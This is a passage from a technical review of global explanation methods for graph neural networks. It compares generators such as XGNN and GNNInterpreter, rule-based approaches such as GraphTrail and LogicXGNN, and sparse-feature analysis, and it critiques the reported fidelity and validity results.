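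The average embedding is a questionable target for a varied class. Suppose half the mutagens contain a nitro group and have the embedding (1, 0), and half contain an amine and have the embedding (0, 1). The average is (0.5, 0.5). A graph with only a nitro group has a cosine of 0.71 with this average, while a graph with both groups and the embedding (1, 1) has a cosine of 1, so the term favours a combination that none of the molecules contain.

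The class average also describes whole graphs, which can be a poor match for the small part that decides the class. *GIN-Graph* (Yue, Qu and Gan, 2025) examined a network that recognises four planted motifs in graphs of more than 50 nodes. Removing the motifs lowered the network's accuracy from over 99% to almost zero, so its predictions depended on them. But the embeddings of the motifs alone were far from those of the complete graphs. Rewarding similarity to the class average therefore pulls the generated graph away from the motif it should reveal.

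### Class probability and training time

Wang and Shen compare the two methods on MUTAG, using 1,000 generated graphs per class. The average probability of the target class was 1.000 for both classes with GNNInterpreter, and 0.986 and 0.991 with XGNN. Training took 12 seconds per class with GNNInterpreter and 128 with XGNN. On Is_Acyclic, XGNN's graphs for the "cyclic" class had a target-class probability of only 0.076. Wang and Shen could not get XGNN to generate graphs with more than two nodes there, despite extensive tuning, and they lacked the code needed to load the original network.

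Random graphs already had an average probability of 0.932 for "non-mutagenic", so 0.991 is only a small improvement. GNNInterpreter's graph for this class had no distinctive pattern, and Wang and Shen suspect that the network predicts "non-mutagenic" whenever it finds no evidence of mutagenicity. Random graphs averaged only 0.068 for "mutagenic", so a high probability for that class is much more informative.

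*MAGE* (Yu and Gao, 2024) tests both methods on six molecular datasets. The three PTC datasets concern cancer in rats and mice, and NCI-H23 concerns lung cancer cells. The table averages the results over both classes. "Valid" is the share of generated graphs that are chemically possible, and the time is for one graph.

| Dataset | Probability, XGNN | Probability, GNNInterpreter | Valid, XGNN | Valid, GNNInterpreter | Seconds, XGNN | Seconds, GNNInterpreter |
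|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagen | 0.941 | 0.924 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 54 | 29 |
| PTC_MR | 0.980 | 0.938 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 62 | 27 |
| PTC_MM | 0.958 | 0.957 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 46 | 17 |
| PTC_FM | 0.967 | 0.970 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 47 | 12 |
| Aids | 0.962 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 19 | 32 |
| NCI-H23 | out of memory | 0.994 | – | 0.60 | – | 21 |

GNNInterpreter is still faster on most datasets, but it no longer has an advantage in probability. Its low average on Aids comes from one class, where the mean was 0.460 and the standard deviation 0.498. That is almost the largest deviation possible for such a mean, so nearly every graph must have scored close to 0 or 1. Some runs may have got stuck at a poor local optimum, a known risk of following a gradient.

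XGNN produced more valid molecules on all five datasets where it ran. Yu and Gao attribute this to XGNN's limit on the number of bonds per atom, so the result isn't evidence that trial and error works better than gradients.

Reproducing these methods has been difficult. Yue and colleagues tried 1,000 hyperparameter settings for GNNInterpreter and still got no valid graph for several classes, partly because the original datasets were no longer available. Since each comparison comes from researchers introducing a competing method, small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better.

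### High scores for graphs unlike the data

XGNN uses explicit rules to prevent unrealistic graphs, and GNNInterpreter uses the class's average embedding, but both safeguards can fail. XGNN's valency rule permits many structures that no chemist would recognise, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that its graphs may not be real compounds. For the "non-mutagenic" class of MUTAG, Yue and colleagues show two unrealistic graphs that the embedding term does not rule out. One has almost every possible edge and the other is practically a single chain, yet both have a class probability of nearly 100% and a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the class's average embedding.

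Yue and colleagues propose a validation score that also considers $x$, the number of edges per node:

$$v = \sqrt[3]{s \cdot p \cdot d}, \qquad d = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-m)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the cosine, $p$ is the class probability, and $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x$ in the class. For "non-mutagenic", $m$ is 1.12 and $\sigma$ is 0.044. A chain of ten atoms has nine bonds, so $x$ is 0.9, and its validation score is only about 0.015 even with $s = 0.9$ and $p = 1$.

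The score rejects the chain, but it would also reject a useful fragment. A nitro group with its attached carbon has four atoms and three bonds, so $x$ is 0.75, even further from a typical molecule's value. A measure based on whole molecules can't distinguish a nonsensical graph from a small part of a sensible one. DISCERN's adjusted degree probabilities address this by allowing for missing bonds at the edge of a fragment.

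An unrealistic graph can still be useful if it suggests a hypothesis about the network that we can test. GNNInterpreter's graph for the House-X class did not match the planted motif, a house with extra diagonals. Wang and Shen guessed from this graph that the network uses only the number and colours of each node's neighbours. They drew eight other motifs that satisfy this rule and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The network assigned between 55% and 88% of these graphs to House-X, depending on the motif.

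A similar test for Complete-4, four nodes that are all connected to each other, gave a less clear result. Six of the seven false motifs had an average probability of about 0.59 for the class. The seventh also satisfied the proposed rule, but the network almost never assigned it to the class, so the rule was incomplete.

### Later generators

More recent methods learn from the data what a realistic graph looks like. GIN-Graph, by Yue and colleagues, trains a generator alongside a second network that tries to distinguish generated graphs from real ones. Gradients from this network and the GNN train the generator to produce graphs that pass as real and that the GNN assigns to the target class. For "mutagenic" on MUTAG, the 100 best graphs had an average validation score of 0.876, compared with 0.417 for GNNInterpreter. This score favours GIN-Graph, which learns the typical number of edges from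 real graphs during training. Neither method's graphs showed that NO₂ and NH₂ groups are both evidence of mutagenicity, so generating many graphs still didn't capture the variety within the class.

*D4Explainer* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) returns to a kind of search. It trains a network to remove noise from graphs in the dataset, then starts from a random graph. In each round, the network generates about 20 denoised graphs, and the method keeps the one with the highest class probability under the GNN and adds back slightly less noise than in the round before. No gradient passes through the GNN. For six-node graphs on a mutagenicity dataset, the average probability was 0.832 after 100 rounds, compared with 0.523 for XGNN. D4Explainer's average was 0.524 after ten rounds, so the repeated selection accounts for much of the gain.

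MAGE builds molecules from larger pieces. It cuts the training molecules into fragments such as rings, selects those related to a class, and trains a generator to assemble them. All its molecules were valid because it discards chemically impossible combinations. Their class probability averaged about 0.99. Training on Mutagen took about nine minutes, after which each new molecule took milliseconds.

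That high probability is weak evidence of what the network relies on. When Yu and Gao trained the generator only to imitate molecules that the GNN assigns to the class, without rewarding the class score, the probabilities were still 0.983 and 0.989. The assembly step uses the GNN to choose between arrangements, but a realistic molecule of the right class will usually score well anyway, and it may contain many atoms that don't matter to the classification.

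*Globally Interpretable Graph Learning via Distribution Matching* (Nian, Chang and colleagues, 2023) removes the class score from the objective and matches only average embeddings. At many points during the network's training, the method adjusts one or more graphs per class until their average embedding is close to that of the training graphs in the class. With two graphs, a nitro compound and an amine can together match the average of (0.5, 0.5). Two copies of a graph with that embedding would match equally well, so the objective allows variety but doesn't require it.

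Nian and colleagues also train a new network on the generated graphs and check whether it makes the same predictions as the original. On MUTAG, networks trained on graphs from XGNN and GNNInterpreter soon diverged from the original. This test is demanding for both methods because they were designed to explain a trained network, not to replace its training data.

### Search and gradients on the same target

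GNNInterpreter shows that a search isn't necessary to find graphs with high class scores. It is still unclear whether a search finds better ones, because none of these comparisons changes only the optimiser. XGNN and GNNInterpreter have different objectives and rules, and D4Explainer draws its candidates from a model of the data. DISCERN's tree search did better than XGNN++ on DISCERN's own measures, but XGNN++ learns from rewards, so that comparison doesn't test gradients through the GNN. There seems to be no published comparison of tree search and gradient ascent on the same target.

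Such a test would be fairly simple. Both optimisers could maximise GNNInterpreter's objective with the same node limit, valency rule and number of GNN runs. The comparison should use the final graphs with whole edges, not the soft graphs.

An activation rule would be a harder target for gradient ascent. If a component in the rule is inactive on the current graph, its gradient is zero, so the gradient can't show which edge would activate it. Tree search can find such an edge by trying it. Gradient ascent could avoid the problem by using the component's value before the ReLU, which still changes when the component is inactive. However, this works directly only in the rule's own layer, because inactive components in earlier layers can still block the gradient.

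## Turning activation patterns into logical rules: neuron concepts, ActiMine-GNN and LogicXGNN

An example graph doesn't show which of its details matter. A logical condition, such as "a nitrogen with two oxygen neighbours", specifies only those details. Several methods therefore use conditions to describe what neurons respond to, and subgraphs to illustrate or check the conditions. Some also combine conditions into rules that predict the network's output.

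### A condition for each neuron

*Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis*, by Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues, presents a search for the condition that best describes where a single neuron fires. The paper calls such a condition a concept, whereas GCExplainer uses that word for a cluster of embeddings. A person first chooses a short list of base concepts for each dataset. For molecules, these include "is element X" and "is next to element X", and for social networks they include conditions on a node's degree. The search then combines them with "and", "or" and "not". The number of combinations grows exponentially with their length, so a beam search keeps only the best ones at each step.

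The score compares the nodes that satisfy the concept, $C_G$, with the nodes where neuron $k$ exceeds a threshold, $A_G$, and averages over the graphs in the dataset $D$:

$$\mathrm{Score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{G \in D} \frac{|C_G \cap A_G|}{|C_G \cup A_G|}\cdot\frac{\sum_{v \in C_G \cap A_G} h_{v,k}}{\sum_{v \in G} h_{v,k}}$$

The first factor is the overlap between the two sets of nodes. The second is the share of the neuron's total activation that the overlap contains. (The printed formula has a minus sign that would make the search choose the worst concept, but the reported scores are positive.)

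Suppose a neuron has the value 2 at the nitrogen of a nitro group, 1 at each of its oxygens, 0.5 at the carbon next to it and 0 elsewhere. The molecule also has one oxygen outside the nitro group. With a threshold of 0.7, three concepts score as follows.

| Concept | Overlap | Share of activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Nitrogen or oxygen | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
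| Nitrogen, or oxygen next to nitrogen | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

For each neuron, the method chooses the threshold that gives the best score. With a threshold of 0.3, the carbon would count as active too, and the last score would fall to 0.67. Adjustable thresholds avoid a weakness of INSIDE-GNN, which can't detect a neuron whose activation is above zero at every atom but much higher at nitro groups.

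Xuanyuan and colleagues applied the search to networks for MUTAG and three other datasets. On MUTAG they found detectors for carbon rings and NO₂ groups, and a neuron that fires at atoms belonging to neither. On IMDB-Binary, where nodes are actors and the class is a film's genre, degree alone described many neurons perfectly. One neuron fires at actors with at most seven neighbours and counts towards "action", while another fires at actors with at most five and counts towards "romance". This odd difference is obvious from the conditions but would probably have been hard to see from two example graphs.

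Many neurons fit their descriptions much less well. The explanation for "mutagenic" on MUTAG shows four neurons, with scores of 0.93 for the NO₂ detector and 0.53, 0.51 and 0.45 for the others. Xuanyuan and colleagues measured each neuron's importance by how differently it contributes to the two class scores, so a neuron that adds the same amount to both has zero importance. The most important neurons tended to have description scores around 0.5. The researchers consider that good enough, but a score of 0.5 means that the condition misses much of the neuron's activity or covers many nodes where the neuron is inactive.

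They also tried to measure neurons' importance by erasing them, but this worked poorly because GNNs learn so many redundant neurons. This supports the earlier concern about silencing activation patterns one at a time.

Longer training made the neurons harder to describe. Two MUTAG networks trained for 100 and 400 passes through the data had the same test accuracy but considerably different scores for how well concepts described their neurons. In ten-layer networks, the average score fell from layer to layer. The experiments don't show whether a low score means that the neuron mixes several features or only that the vocabulary lacks the right concept.

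The comparison with XGNN is visual. Xuanyuan and colleagues report that XGNN's graphs for "mutagenic" contained no carbon rings, whereas Yuan and colleagues, who developed XGNN, did find rings. The two groups used different networks and different implementations of XGNN, so this is weak evidence about which kind of explanation is better.

A condition can also contain accidental details, just as an example graph can. In an earlier example, chlorine always accompanied nitrogen, so "next to nitrogen" and "next to nitrogen and chlorine" would get the same score.

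### ActiMine-GNN: frequent patterns and a decision tree

Raj and Mileo, in *ActiMine-GNN*, a workshop paper from 2025, return to combinations of neurons. Their aim is to avoid INSIDE-GNN's slow search, which updates its background model after every rule. The method works on each layer separately:

1. Mark each component of a node's embedding as active if it exceeds a threshold, which can differ between components.
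2. List the combinations of components that are active together at a minimum share of all nodes, between 1% and 10%.
3. Drop a combination if a longer one occurs at exactly the same nodes.
4. Rank the rest by how strongly they point to one class, and keep at most 100.
5. Measure how often each combination occurs in each graph, and train a decision tree with at most four tests in a row to predict the class.

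FP-growth, a standard algorithm for finding products that people often buy together, carries out the second step. It merges nodes with similar sets of active components into a compact tree, so it doesn't have to test each combination separately.

Each path through the decision tree is a rule. One rule for BA-2motifs predicts "ring" if pattern 13 and pattern 27 each occur at one or more nodes. Unlike INSIDE-GNN rules, these rules can require a minimum number of matching nodes. But they still describe neurons, and their only link to the graph is a mask around the nodes where the patterns occur.

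As Raj and Mileo define the method, the tree learns to predict each graph's true class, not the class the GNN predicts. They rank the patterns by true class too. This hardly matters on BA-2motifs and Aids, where the network is almost always right. On BBBP the network misclassifies 14.5% of the training graphs, so a tree that fitted the true classes perfectly would disagree with it on all of those graphs, and would describe the data better than it describes the network.

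Raj and Mileo also trained a larger model on the rule counts. They describe its agreement with the GNN as high but give no number, so we can't compare it with the agreement of INSIDE-GNN's decision tree.

The main results are for masks from the second layer. Fidelity here is the share of graphs whose predicted class stays the same when only the mask is kept, so it is closer to Fidelity− than to Fidelity+. Sparsity here is the share of nodes kept. Each cell gives the fidelity, with the reported sparsity in brackets.

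| Method | BA-2motifs | Aids | BBBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ActiMine-GNN | 0.94 (0.18) | 0.91 (0.15) | 0.88 (0.17) |
| GNNExplainer | 0.38 (0.61) | 0.49 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) |
| PGExplainer | 0.35 (0.95) | 0.46 (0.54) | 0.51 (0.53) |
| PGM-Explainer | 0.90 (0.65) | 0.47 (0.85) | 0.48 (0.88) |

Raj and Mileo's table may report sparsity as the share of the graph kept for ActiMine-GNN but as the share left out for its competitors, which could explain why ActiMine-GNN appears to preserve the prediction with much smaller masks. If PGExplainer's value were also the share kept, it would keep 95% of each BA-2motifs graph but preserve the class only 35% of the time, which is hard to believe. PGExplainer's three sparsities also almost exactly match those from the DISCERN experiments, where sparsity means the share left out. If they mean the same here, PGExplainer kept only 5% of each BA-2motifs graph,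 and the claim that ActiMine-GNN has the smallest masks is wrong.

The way masks are selected also favours ActiMine-GNN. For each graph, Raj and Mileo try four ways of building the mask and keep the one with the highest fidelity. They leave out graphs where no rule applies. On Aids, a mask with 15% of the nodes contains only two or three atoms. If the network put nearly every fragment that small in the larger class, any such mask would score about 0.8.

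Infidelity, the remaining score, adds no information because Raj and Mileo define it as one minus fidelity. They interpret the low values (0.06, 0.09 and 0.12) as evidence that the marked nodes are necessary, but they calculate these values without deleting anything. A mask around one of two interchangeable nitro groups would have a perfect infidelity of 0, although neither group is necessary.

They do describe one deletion, in which removing a single marked node from a five-node ring changes the prediction to "house". They report that this happens in 94% of the graphs where the rule applies, and give it as the source of the 0.94 fidelity. Changing the prediction by deleting a node is a different result from preserving the class by keeping only the mask, so it is unclear which experiment the number comes from.

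### GraphTrail: a formula over computation trees

Armgaan, Dalmia and colleagues, in *GRAPHTRAIL* (2024), build their rules from computation trees, the unrolled neighbourhoods that determine node embeddings. A graph with 30 nodes has an enormous number of subgraphs but only 30 computation trees, so the list of candidates stays manageable. GraphTrail works as follows:

1. Unroll the neighbourhood of every node in the dataset and keep one copy of each distinct tree.
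2. Pool only the embeddings that belong to a chosen set of trees, and measure how well the network still classifies. Repeat this for many sets to estimate each tree's Shapley value.
3. Keep the trees with the highest values. On most datasets, going beyond about 50 brought little improvement.
4. Search for a short formula with "and", "or", "not" and "exclusive or" that matches the network's predictions for a class.
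5. For display, replace each tree with the most common ego-graph that unrolls into it.

The second step uses the true classes, but the fourth uses the network's predictions. A structure that mainly leads the network to wrong answers will have a low Shapley value, so the formula may omit it.

On Mutagen, which these papers call Mutagenicity, the formulas agreed with the network on 72% of test graphs. GLGExplainer, an earlier method, reached 62%. It clusters the masks from PGExplainer and writes formulas over the clusters. Armgaan and colleagues also tested GLGExplainer with each cluster replaced by one representative subgraph, because that subgraph is what a reader sees. Its score fell from 62% to 53% on Mutagen and from 48% to 0% on BAMultiShapes, a synthetic dataset with planted houses, wheels and grids.

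They scored their own formulas only over trees, before the replacement in the last step. They acknowledge that this replacement is partly arbitrary, because any other subgraph with the same computation trees would give a formula with the same fidelity.

### LogicXGNN: combining shape and activation

In *LOGICXGNN*, Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give each condition, which they call a predicate, a definite link to subgraphs. A predicate combines the shape of a node's ego-graph, ignoring node labels, with an activation pattern at that node. They encode the shape as a Weisfeiler-Lehman hash, a short code that is the same for identical shapes.

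Geng and colleagues choose the components of the activation pattern by training a decision tree to predict the network's output from the pooled embedding. The tree selects a few informative components and a threshold for each. They then apply the same thresholds to individual nodes.

In the toy example, a one-layer network classifies five graphs, and a threshold of 0.18 on one component separates the classes. Six predicates occur in these graphs, but the final rule uses only one, which holds for nodes with exactly two neighbours. The rule is therefore "class 1 if some node has degree 2, otherwise class 0".

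Applying a graph-level threshold to individual nodes loses some information. Under mean pooling, a graph whose four nodes have the values 0.5, 0, 0 and 0 has an average of 0.125, which is below the threshold of 0.18, but the node with value 0.5 still counts as active. A predicate records only whether such a node exists, so it can be true for graphs on both sides of the threshold. Larger trees can correct some of these errors by adding more predicates, but this makes the rules longer.

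To learn the final rules, Geng and colleagues make a table of which predicates occur in which training graphs and fit another decision tree to the network's predictions. They include only graphs that the network classifies correctly, so the tree isn't fitted to any of the network's mistakes, which are often what a user most needs explained.

The last step translates predicates into conditions on node labels. In each shape, positions that are interchangeable by symmetry, such as the two outer atoms of an open chain of three, form a group. A small decision tree then learns which labels in each group produce the activation pattern. With the weights from graph A, the second component for a carbon in the middle of such a chain is 1.15 if both outer atoms are carbons, 0.33 if one is a carbon and the other a nitrogen, and 0 if both are nitrogens. If the threshold is 0.5, the tree would learn "no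 nitrogen among the outer atoms".

This condition shows which labels matter, which a median ego-graph or a graph generated by DISCERN cannot do. Geng and colleagues also show the five most common real ego-graphs for each predicate, with the share of cases each covers. On real data, the conditions can be harder to read. For example, one predicate for BBBP has two alternative cases, one of which requires no oxygen at certain positions, at least two carbon-oxygen bonds at others, and no carbon-nitrogen bond among those.

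### Scoring what the reader sees

Geng and colleagues propose data-grounded fidelity to test rules in their final form. They look for each displayed subgraph in a test graph, evaluate the rules, and compare the result with the network's prediction:

$$\mathrm{Fid}_D = \frac{\sum_G w_{y(G)}\,\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(G) = y(G)\big]}{\sum_G w_{y(G)}}$$

Here $y(G)$ is the class the network predicts, $\hat y(G)$ is the class the rules predict, and the weights $w$ keep the larger class from dominating. A graph counts as an error if the rules for both classes apply to it or if the rules for neither class apply.

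Suppose the network puts 90 graphs in one class and 10 in the other. Rules that always predict the larger class agree with the network on 90% of the graphs, but the rules' data-grounded fidelity is 50% if both classes have the same total weight. Ambiguous rules can score even lower. The following table compares scores in percent before and after the translation into subgraphs.

| Dataset | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, subgraphs | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, subgraphs | LogicXGNN, data-grounded |
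|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 57.5 | 31.1 | 84.7 | 79.8 | 82.7 |
| BBBP | 52.5 | – | 97.2 | 50.0 | 85.3 |
| Mutagen | 62.2 | 39.0 | 73.9 | 65.9 | 81.4 |
| NCI1 | 58.1 | 9.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 73.8 |
| IMDB-Binary | 53.5 | 0.0 | 66.7 | 35.4 | 74.2 |

Geng and colleagues write in their introduction that GraphTrail reaches 66% in concept space on Mutagen, although none of its explanation subgraphs is chemically valid. Their results contradict both claims. GraphTrail scores 73.9% in concept space and 65.9% after the translation, and on average 61.9% of its subgraphs were valid.

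The description fits BBBP, where none of GraphTrail's subgraphs was valid and its score fell from 97.2% to exactly 50.0%. This happened because GraphTrail writes a formula for one class and assigns all other graphs to the opposite class. Subgraphs that occur in no molecule never match, so every molecule ends up in the same class. A method can therefore score highly in concept space even when its subgraphs are of no use to a chemist.

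Geng and colleagues traced the invalid subgraphs to a bug in GraphTrail's published code, which assigns atom labels to the wrong nodes when it converts a tree back into a graph. A comment in the code marks the assumption behind this assignment as incorrect. The ego-graphs in GraphTrail's last step come from real molecules, so a correct program should produce valid subgraphs. GraphTrail's scores therefore apply only to the published software, and a repaired version might do much better.

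The comparison also uses a looser matching rule for LogicXGNN. For GraphTrail and GLGExplainer, a concept counts as present only if a graph contains the displayed subgraph. For LogicXGNN, it also counts if a neighbourhood of the right shape satisfies the learned label conditions, even if it matches none of the displayed examples. Users see those conditions, so including them is reasonable, but they give LogicXGNN a more flexible way to describe concepts. Restricting it to its five displayed ego-graphs per predicate would show how much of its lead comes from better subgraphs.

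Searching for a subgraph can also change what a tree means. A computation tree may describe a carbon with exactly two neighbours, but the corresponding three-atom subgraph also occurs around carbons with three or four. Some of GraphTrail's loss may come from this mismatch rather than from poorly chosen ego-graphs. Requiring the centre to have the same number of neighbours would remove part of the problem.

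### How well LogicXGNN's rules describe a network

LogicXGNN has the highest data-grounded fidelity on all five datasets, on average about 21 percentage points above GraphTrail. Its subgraphs are always valid because they come from the data. When Geng and colleagues ran the whole process, including training the network, three times, 67% of the subgraphs for Mutagen appeared in all three runs, compared with 37.5% for GraphTrail.

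The paper's claim of a speed-up of 10 to 100 times is roughly right compared with GraphTrail. On Mutagen, LogicXGNN took ten minutes, GLGExplainer took twelve minutes, and GraphTrail took about five and a half hours. On the much larger Reddit, Twitch and GitHub datasets, only LogicXGNN finished within 12 hours.

Its results on those datasets vary widely. On Reddit it agrees with the network on 87% of graphs after weighting. On Twitch the reported average is 59.7%, but the three individual runs scored 57.5%, 57.8% and 55.0%, which average 56.8%. The Twitch rules explain very little of the network's behaviour, since always giving the same answer would score 50%.

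Some of the perfect scores are also uninformative. LogicXGNN had 100% fidelity to two other types of network on BAMultiShapes, but both networks were only 47.5% accurate. They probably gave every graph the same class, in which case a rule that always predicts that class would be perfectly faithful.

The known rule for BAMultiShapes assigns a graph to class 1 if it contains exactly two of the three planted shapes. Geng and colleagues report that their rules with up to five tests recover parts of it, including "wheel and grid" as predicates 280 and 113 together. But the rules they print for class 1 contain two cases that differ only in whether predicate 113 is present, so predicate 113 has no effect and the rule doesn't require both shapes.

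They write that rules with up to ten tests recover the planted rule completely. Such rules would always give the right class, so they can't also describe the network, which misclassifies about 20% of the graphs. Fitting the rules only to correctly classified graphs pushes the method towards rules that predict the true class.

Geng and colleagues call the predicates faithful to the model because the method constructs them to fit the model's predictions. But fitting the predictions doesn't show that the network relies on the same conditions. We could test a rule by editing molecules so that one of its conditions no longer holds and checking whether the network's prediction changes as the rule implies.

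### LogiX-GIN: building the logic into the network

GraphTrail and LogicXGNN approximate a trained network. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet, 2025) instead introduces LogiX-GIN, a GNN with logic layers. Its rules are part of the computation that makes the prediction. Plantevit and Robardet had also worked on INSIDE-GNN.

A numerical unit can be equivalent to a logical rule if its inputs are all 0 or 1. For example, a unit that multiplies its three inputs by 2, 1 and 1 and fires if the sum is at least 2 will fire exactly when the first input is 1 or both of the others are. Such a rule can be read exactly from the weights, whereas a decision tree fitted to the outputs of an ordinary network always leaves some error.

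Palumbo, Ragno and colleagues (2026) explain that the layers of LogiX-GIN translate directly into graded modal logic. In this logic, a condition describes a node by its label and by how many of its neighbours satisfy another condition, as in "a nitrogen with at least two oxygen neighbours". Conditions can build on one another, so a second layer could detect a carbon next to such a nitrogen.

The language suits message passing because each layer also collects information from a node's neighbours, and it has similar limits. For example, a condition can count neighbours but can't require two of them to be bonded to each other. A chemist may also have to combine several layers of conditions before recognising a familiar group.

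According to *The DM2L team publishes at NeurIPS 2025*, an announcement from the researchers' laboratory, LIRIS, the design ensures that explanations are faithful to the model's internal computations. This is a stronger basis for faithfulness than selecting a subgraph with a detector, because no information can bypass the rules if they are the computation itself. The guarantee holds only if the readable rules include everything that affects the output, so rules simplified for display would have to be tested against the full network again.

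Such a restriction usually lowers accuracy, since the network can use only functions that translate into rules. Ragno and colleagues describe LogiX-GIN's predictive performance as competitive, but it could still lose some accuracy, and the loss may differ between tasks. A comparison with an ordinary graph isomorphism network with the same number of layers and the same training data would measure that loss. Rules may be sufficient for a task that depends on a few chemical groups, but a property that depends on many weak influences would be harder to express in rules short enough to read.

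Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) developed a related method, LogiX, for existing networks. It trains a logic layer to approximate part of the network, so it shares the limitation of other surrogates. The rules are exact for the logic layer but only approximate for the original network.

### Sparse features in GNN embeddings

Most of these methods treat single neurons as the basic units, although a neuron can take part in several features. Suppose a layer represents a nitro group by the direction (1, 1, 0) and an amine by (0, 1, 1), so the second neuron fires for both. An atom near both groups might have the embedding (2, 3, 1), whose activation pattern is (1, 1, 1). The embedding is twice the nitro direction plus the amine direction, but the pattern doesn't show the two parts or their strengths.

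A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from the embeddings, without class labels or a vocabulary of concepts. It represents each embedding as a sum of a few feature vectors:

$$h_v \approx \sum_j z_{v,j}\, w_j$$

The vectors $w_j$ are the same for all nodes. The number $z_{v,j}$ is the strength of feature $j$ at node $v$, and at most $k$ of these numbers are nonzero at any node. There can be many more features than neurons, as long as few are active at once.

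*Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies this method to the node embeddings of GraphCast, a GNN that forecasts the weather. Every node has a fixed position on the globe, so a world map can show where a feature is active. Atoms in different molecules have no shared positions, so a molecule classifier's features can't be mapped this way.

*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) analyses SynFlowNet, a model that designs molecules. An autoencoder compresses each 256-component embedding into 128 numbers, most of which should be close to zero. The paper then correlates these numbers with known properties, such as polarity and how readily a molecule dissolves in fat. Because the embeddings have already been pooled, a number that correlates with polarity doesn't show which atoms are responsible.

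Nobody seems to have used ego-graphs to illustrate a GNN's sparse features, although the tools exist. The simplest way would be to find the atoms where a feature is strongest and display their ego-graphs, as GCExplainer does for the nodes nearest a cluster centre.

DISCERN's tree search could also use a feature's strength as its target. Strength can guide the search better than an activation rule because it rises gradually as a graph gets closer to the feature. But it has no natural maximum, so the search might repeat the relevant group until it reaches the node limit.

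Finding a feature this way doesn't show that later layers use it, since the autoencoder learns only to reconstruct embeddings. To test whether they do, we could subtract $z_{v,j}\,w_j$ from the embedding of each node where the feature is active and run the remaining layers. In the example above, this would remove the nitro feature and leave the amine, (0, 1, 1), intact. Silencing the first two neurons would also remove the nitro feature, but it would damage the amine.
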